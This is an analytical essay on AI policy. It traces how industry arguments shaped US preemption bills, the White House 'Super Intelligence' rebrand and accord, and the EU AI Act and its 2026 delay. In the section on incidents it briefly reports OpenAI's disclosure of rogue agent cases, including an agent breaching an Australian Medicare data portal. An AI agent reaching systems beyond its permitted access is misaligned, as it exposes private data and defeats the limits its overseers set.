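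The bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June 2026 addresses several of the objections from the year before. It would displace state laws on AI development for three years instead of ten, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This is closer to Google's 2025 request about "frontier AI development" than the House's moratorium was. The bill also offers a federal substitute, under which outside auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) explains that the draft would also write existing federal programs into law.

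These changes did not satisfy the opponents. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, unions and consumer advocates objected, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Tech Times described the draft in its headline as freezing consumer protections. This is also a frame, and an imprecise one, because the draft leaves in place state laws on how companies use AI.

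As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed that draft, the FRONTIER Act or the September Senate draft, so the state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end "America's AI patchwork". "Patchwork" is the industry's favorite word for state laws, which a supporter of state regulation might instead call fifty experiments. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith use the word without endorsing the industry's remedy, which suggests how ordinary it has become.

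### The accord and the new name

On September 29, 2026, the White House changed its AI policy and began calling AI "Super Intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Lawler, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, 2026). The accord is a voluntary framework for self-regulation (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

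The voluntary accord resembles the June draft in its use of auditors, but it differs greatly in that companies can leave it and it does not displace any state law. Congress could use the accord as a starting point for a federal standard, but companies could also cite it to argue that they do not need one.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". He explained in the order that the technology had far exceeded what people envisioned when they coined the old term, and that the new one better captured its "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In speeches he said more simply that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and at the signing he said that the old name suggested a hoax.

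Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash would slow AI's development, and he presents the name "super intelligence" as part of an effort to change public opinion. The timing, five weeks before the midterms, fits that explanation. But Trump had complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025, long before the worst of the backlash, according to *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). He also suggested "supreme intelligence" that December, while signing the order against state laws. He may simply dislike the word, and his advisers may have had a reason to go along with him in 2026.

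Industry followed the president's wording. Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang began to call data centers "super intelligence factories". Other companies told Lawler privately that they would use "SI" with the president and the federal government but did not expect the term to spread further. A lobbyist quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) said that insisting on "AI" "isn't a fight you need to pick". Companies' use of the term is therefore poor evidence of what they think about AI, since the words they use with officials can come from the officials.

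The order leaves the law unchanged for now. It gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human goals. Dickey adds in *AI by any other name?* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

That proposal could matter more than the slogan. AI developers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban it. If federal law used almost the same word for a spam filter, his ban would be harder to explain, and whoever drafted it would need another word for those systems. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said Congress will reserve the term for models at or near that level. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

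Nobody has shown that the new name makes people like AI more or want less regulation. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53 percent preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence". The CNN analyst Harry Enten found that the old term led Google searches in all 50 states, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026). These figures measure whether people have adopted the name, but hearing officials use it could still make people who say "AI" feel slightly better or worse about the technology.

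The word "super" could well make people more afraid. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP, in a report published on eNCA's site, that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" seems "far more worrisome". In an October poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), so a name that advertises rapid progress may not reassure them.

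Labels can affect opinion. In two experiments published in 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues described the same kinds of decision-making software using different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term changed how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. A researcher could test Trump's term by adapting the method of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which surveyed people before and after they read packets that described AI in either human-like or plain language. Half the packets would say "artificial" and half "super", with every other word the same.

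### Did the incidents bring safety back?

In December 2025 Trump wanted the lightest possible rules, and nine months later he had AI companies promising to restrain themselves. Events may explain this change better than anything the companies said, since officials who read about AI incidents can see that AI can be dangerous without hearing it from a lobbyist. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

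The dates cast some doubt on this explanation. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, which includes twice-yearly audits, on June 4. A 269-page bill takes months to write, so the incidents of May and June probably had no influence on the audits. The same month, the White House promoted security alongside innovation in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), although it still boasted of removing "overreaching and harmful" policies. In July, Anthropic asked for a power to block dangerous models. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

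The delay also makes it harder to separate an event from its framing. An agent's misbehavior inside a company affects politics only when somebody discloses it, and the company usually chooses when to disclose it and how to describe it. Also in September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). The midterms were near, and 58 percent of voters were dissatisfied with Trump's approach to AI in a Quinnipiac poll that eNCA cites.

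In July 2023, two months after AI executives signed the statement on extinction, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, including outside testing. No comparable run of agent incidents had preceded those commitments, so companies and presidents can reach such agreements without one. But Trump had shown much less interest in them than Biden, and it may have taken real incidents to move him. The incidents probably help explain why he acted in September. They explain less well what he asked for, since the June draft already included outside audits. Notes showing when White House officials learned of each incident and when they began to negotiate the accord would help settle whether the incidents prompted it.

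### The four tests

OpenAI and Google made the patchwork argument before the House wrote its moratorium and before Trump signed his order. But the argument is older than the AI industry, so the timing is weak evidence that the companies influenced either measure.

The order uses the wording of the argument about differences between states almost exactly, but it fits the argument's logic less well. That logic implies a common rule, yet the moratorium contained none, and the order could only attack state laws while Trump waited for Congress to write one. Trump also objects in the order that Colorado's discrimination law could force AI to give false answers, which would apply just as much if all 50 states had passed the same law. The June 2026 draft fits the argument much better because it would put federal rules in place of the state rules it displaces.

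Senators had rival frames, which prevailed in July 2025. Their effect is also easier to trace than that of the patchwork argument. Exemptions for children and artists were missing from the May House text, appeared in the June 29 compromise after Blackburn objected, and influenced the December order. This is one of the clearest examples in American AI policy of a frame changing a draft, and the people who used it were opposing most of the industry.

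The case for explanations other than framing is strongest for the executive order. Trump needed no votes to sign it, he had already promised to remove barriers to AI, and his adviser David Sacks shared the industry's dislike of state rules. Leading the Future began raising money in August, after the Senate vote. That fundraising could have made Republicans more willing to support the president's second attempt at preemption, but they still left it out of the defense bill that autumn.

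## Case study: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union has a single binding law on AI, something Congress has failed to pass. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in all 27 member countries, so companies have argued in Brussels less about a patchwork of laws than about what the Act regulates and when its duties begin. The European Commission proposes the laws that settle such questions, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the final text.

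### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and sorted them by risk.

| Level of risk | Uses, in the 2021 proposal | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, most live biometric identification by police in public places | Ban |
| High | Safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices; systems in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
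| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Everything else | No new duties |

Hiring software fits easily into this scheme, but a model that can write poems, computer code and job advertisements has no single use. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational corporations, describes policymakers scrambling once they realized that the proposed law did not cover such models. The 2021 proposal did not cover them, but later drafts did. By June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, the French government, which then chaired the Council, had put forward articles on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT made the issue urgent, and in 2023 Parliament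 wrote separate duties for the underlying models.

The final Act keeps the four levels and adds rules for models. The provider of any general-purpose AI model must:

- document how it built and tested the model, and show regulators the documents if they ask;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

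Most open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform other companies. The Act is stricter about models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and the Commission can designate other models. Their providers must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
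- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

A provider that breaks the rules on models faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What OpenAI asked for

TIME used freedom of information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's contacts with the Commission. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes notes of two meetings and a seven-page white paper from September 2022. At the first meeting, in June 2022, OpenAI's staff worried that officials would classify more and more systems as high-risk by default. At the second, in March 2023, they demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and stressed the value of releasing models and adjusting them as people use them.

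In the white paper, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company made four main requests. Perrigo compared some of them with Parliament's position of June 2023, which he called the final text but which negotiators later changed. The table compares the requests with the 2024 law.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | The Act, as adopted in 2024 |
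|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules if the provider bans high-risk uses, checks for misuse and takes reasonable precautions | Partly: such systems are not high-risk by default, but their models have separate duties |
| Drop a clause that would make AI high-risk if its text could pass for a person's | Yes: labeling rules apply instead |
| Let providers make safety updates without a new assessment | Partly: changes planned at the first assessment are exempt, but safety updates as such are not |
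| Leave out low-risk tasks in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Mostly: the Act exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision |

OpenAI made a good argument for its first request. The draft would have denied the exemption to providers that had reason to think people might misuse their systems. As OpenAI pointed out, a company could then keep its exemption by not looking for misuse. But OpenAI's alternative was largely a set of precautions it said it already took. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that OpenAI was in effect asking to be trusted to regulate itself. He complained that AI companies boast of their safety measures but object to proposals to make those measures a legal minimum.

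The paper's influence is hard to judge because others were asking for similar things. Google, Microsoft and the Biden administration also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses. The administration warned in October 2022 that risk-management duties for every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). The clause on humanlike text was also obviously flawed, because it could have classified a program that writes birthday greetings as high-risk.

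In public, Altman was asking for more regulation, and in May 2023 he proposed to the Senate an agency that would license a few very capable models. The white paper does not quite contradict that proposal, because the high-risk label could have covered any general-purpose system, not just those few. His remarks in London the same month are harder to reconcile with the proposal. He told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said that it had no plans to leave.

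OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, that the Act had changed substantially since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It also said it had supported a separate category for foundation models, the powerful general models behind products like ChatGPT. This support was a concession because the category came with duties, though lighter ones than those for high-risk systems.

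### European champions

In June 2023 Parliament voted for binding duties on all foundation models. The Council's three largest members, France, Germany and Italy, later tried to remove those duties. They circulated a joint paper on November 18, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In a passage quoted by TechInformed, they argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the underlying technology. They proposed codes of conduct for the models, at first without penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

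Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had been making a similar case. They said Europe needed its own AI companies, or "European champions", to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones, and that strict rules would stop European companies from catching up. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that France and Germany used this argument in the negotiations.

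The start-ups were well connected, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, another campaign group, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models. Mistral had 22 employees and had existed for only a few months, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former colleagues in the government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Birhane and colleagues cite him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry because he became a Mistral shareholder and adviser.

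While in office, O said that "we need more regulation". In 2023 he helped organize a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger the continent's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. His new job could explain the change, as could the arrival of ChatGPT, which made Europe's lag in AI more visible.

The most direct claim of influence comes from Stanislas Polu, a founder of the French start-up Dust, who went to a dinner with President Macron that Mistral also attended. Polu wrote that a week after he made a suggestion, "the highest instance of the state" announced something that followed from it, which had never happened to him before. He may have overestimated his role, and France and Germany had their own reasons to promote domestic companies.

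The final law is a compromise.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | The Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | Assess and reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights | Publish a description of each model | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary |
| Most powerful models | Same duties as other models | Same as other models | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks and report incidents |
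| Binding, with fines | Yes | Not at first | Yes |

The three governments did not get self-regulation, though SOMO writes that their version prevailed. Parliament lost its proposed requirement that makers of ordinary models assess their risks. The outcome most resembles a text the Commission offered that November. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) describes that text as requiring makers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept monitoring. This complicates Kayser-Bril's claim that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the Act after adopting the language of extinction, because her Commission asked for less than Parliament did but more than the three governments did.

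The start-ups got much of what they wanted from the compute threshold. In early 2024 only GPT-4 exceeded it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, so Mistral would have had few duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

In February 2024, before Parliament gave its final approval, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Open Future's *It's infrastructure, stupid* (2024) reports that some critics said Mistral had deceived legislators. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying, but nobody has shown that it was. The deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent, although a European company that rents American computers can still build models that compete with American ones.

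### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain in detail how to assess a systemic risk. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the rules on models. Hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners commented on the drafts, but the model providers had privileged access to the drafting, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

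The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that companies had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final Code, published that July, requires every signatory with a model that poses systemic risk to assess four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
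- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Under the Code, a company must consider risks to fundamental rights when it looks for systemic risks beyond those the Code specifies. It decides for itself whether any of them qualifies, a choice it doesn't have about bioweapons. Birhane and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that the drafters diluted the Code at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

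The Code is better evidence than the public surveys for the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, because its drafters had a single list of systemic risks and removed discrimination from it. They had a legal reason, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a small model can discriminate too. Opponents of the removal could answer that the same definition mentions fundamental rights. The Act also covers discrimination in its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, which was a reasonable defence of the removal until the EU postponed those duties.

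OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, saying that the Code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act.

### "Competitiveness" and "simplification"

The companies had used the word "competitiveness" in their 2023 letter. The word gained authority in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's economy at the Commission's request. He criticized overregulation and named the AI Act as an example. Less than two weeks later, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI". At least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

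The Commission made "simplification" one of its main goals in von der Leyen's second term, which began in December 2024. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, alongside changes to data protection law. The adopted version's official title refers to "the simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules" (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

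The best-known change delays the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline.

"Simplification" describes this change poorly, since companies will face much the same duties, only later. The word also leaves out the people who benefit from the old rules, such as rejected job applicants, who gain nothing from waiting 16 more months for protection.

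The Omnibus loosened some parts of the Act and strengthened others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it added bans, including one on apps that create fake nude images of real people, and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine the models' providers, as planned.

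### Who wanted the delay

The technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. These figures come from an analysis of the EU's lobbying register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, summarized in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Both groups campaign for tighter limits on corporate lobbying. Meta spends the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the industry has 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023.

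In 2026 LobbyControl published a smaller figure, €73 million, but this does not mean that spending fell, because the figure covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. The organizations declared all these amounts themselves, and the amounts cover lobbying on every digital law, not just the AI Act. LobbyControl calls the register inaccurate and found at least 16 declarations across all industries that seemed implausibly high.

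Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the industry's requests with the Commission's proposal. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked for the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after technical standards were ready. The Commission proposed starting them six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or similar help were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Google had asked for permission to use sensitive personal data to check all AI systems for bias, not just high-risk ones, and the proposal allowed this. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act, but the Commission did not propose that.

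DigitalEurope (2026) replied that large technology companies are a small part of its membership and that each member has one vote. It said that manufacturers, health companies and energy firms also struggle with the Act, and that it wanted workable rules and legal certainty. The adopted law supports its point about other industries. Under that law, machinery does not have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules, a change from which Europe's manufacturers had more to gain than OpenAI did. The change followed lobbying by the German chancellor, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

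There are at least three other explanations for the delay.

The advice of Mario Draghi, a former central banker, is the easiest to connect to the Act's text. In September 2025 he called specifically for a pause in the Act's high-risk stage, and the Commission proposed one two months later. According to SOMO, he heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but only one consumer organization while preparing his report. His advice was therefore not wholly independent of industry, though he may still have reached his own conclusion.

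American pressure also increased in 2025. In February, Joel Kaplan of Meta said the company would ask Trump for help when it felt that EU regulators were discriminating against it. The administration also threatened to retaliate over Europe's digital laws. This pressure explains the general mood in Brussels better than it explains the Omnibus. The EU kept the duties on general-purpose models, which burden American developers most directly, and postponed duties that also fall on European banks, employers and hospitals.

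The third explanation is that the standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements, such as appropriate accuracy, and leaves private European standards bodies to specify how companies can meet them. Those bodies were supposed to finish in 2025 but needed at least another year. Without standards, a hospital supplier could spend a great deal on compliance and still not know whether it had done enough. This is a strong reason for a delay, but it does not explain the wider use of sensitive data. Industry representatives often dominate the standards bodies, as SOMO points out, so companies were asking for more time partly because their own experts had not finished the work. That does not show that anyone worked slowly on purpose.

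The Commission knew the standards were late when European companies including Mistral, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy asked it in July 2025 to pause the Act for two years. A spokesman ruled out any pause, but the Commission changed its mind four months later. Internal notes from those months would show whether officials were responding to the standards bodies, Draghi, the US government or the companies.

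### Which arguments reached the law

The claim that the law should regulate applications and not models passes the first of the four tests of influence. Aleph Alpha made it in private before Germany signed the joint paper, which closely follows the same reasoning. But the Commission had built its 2021 proposal on the same idea, so the German government could have got it without Aleph Alpha. The claim fails the second test for the final Act, which regulates models. The argument for European champions did better, because a high compute threshold spares small developers the heaviest duties. But legislators concerned about the most dangerous models would also set a high threshold, so it is unclear from the text which argument led to it.

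Legislators heard competing arguments in both 2023 and 2026. In 2023, Europe's creative industries wanted developers to disclose their training data, and a requirement to publish a summary of it survived the December negotiations. In 2026, digital rights advocates could not stop the delay, but legislators still added a ban on fake nude images while simplifying the Act. As with American chatbot laws, legislators acted on a harm with an obvious victim even when the general mood favored lighter rules.

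On the last test, the effect of the "competitiveness" frame is harder to separate from other causes than that of any American frame except perhaps the patchwork argument. The frame came before the Omnibus, and its language appears throughout the debate. But officials might have postponed the high-risk duties without it, because the standards did not exist. The proposal tied the start of those duties to the standards, and legislators replaced that link with fixed dates in the final law. Companies therefore know when they must comply, but they are no longer guaranteed guidance on how to do so by then.
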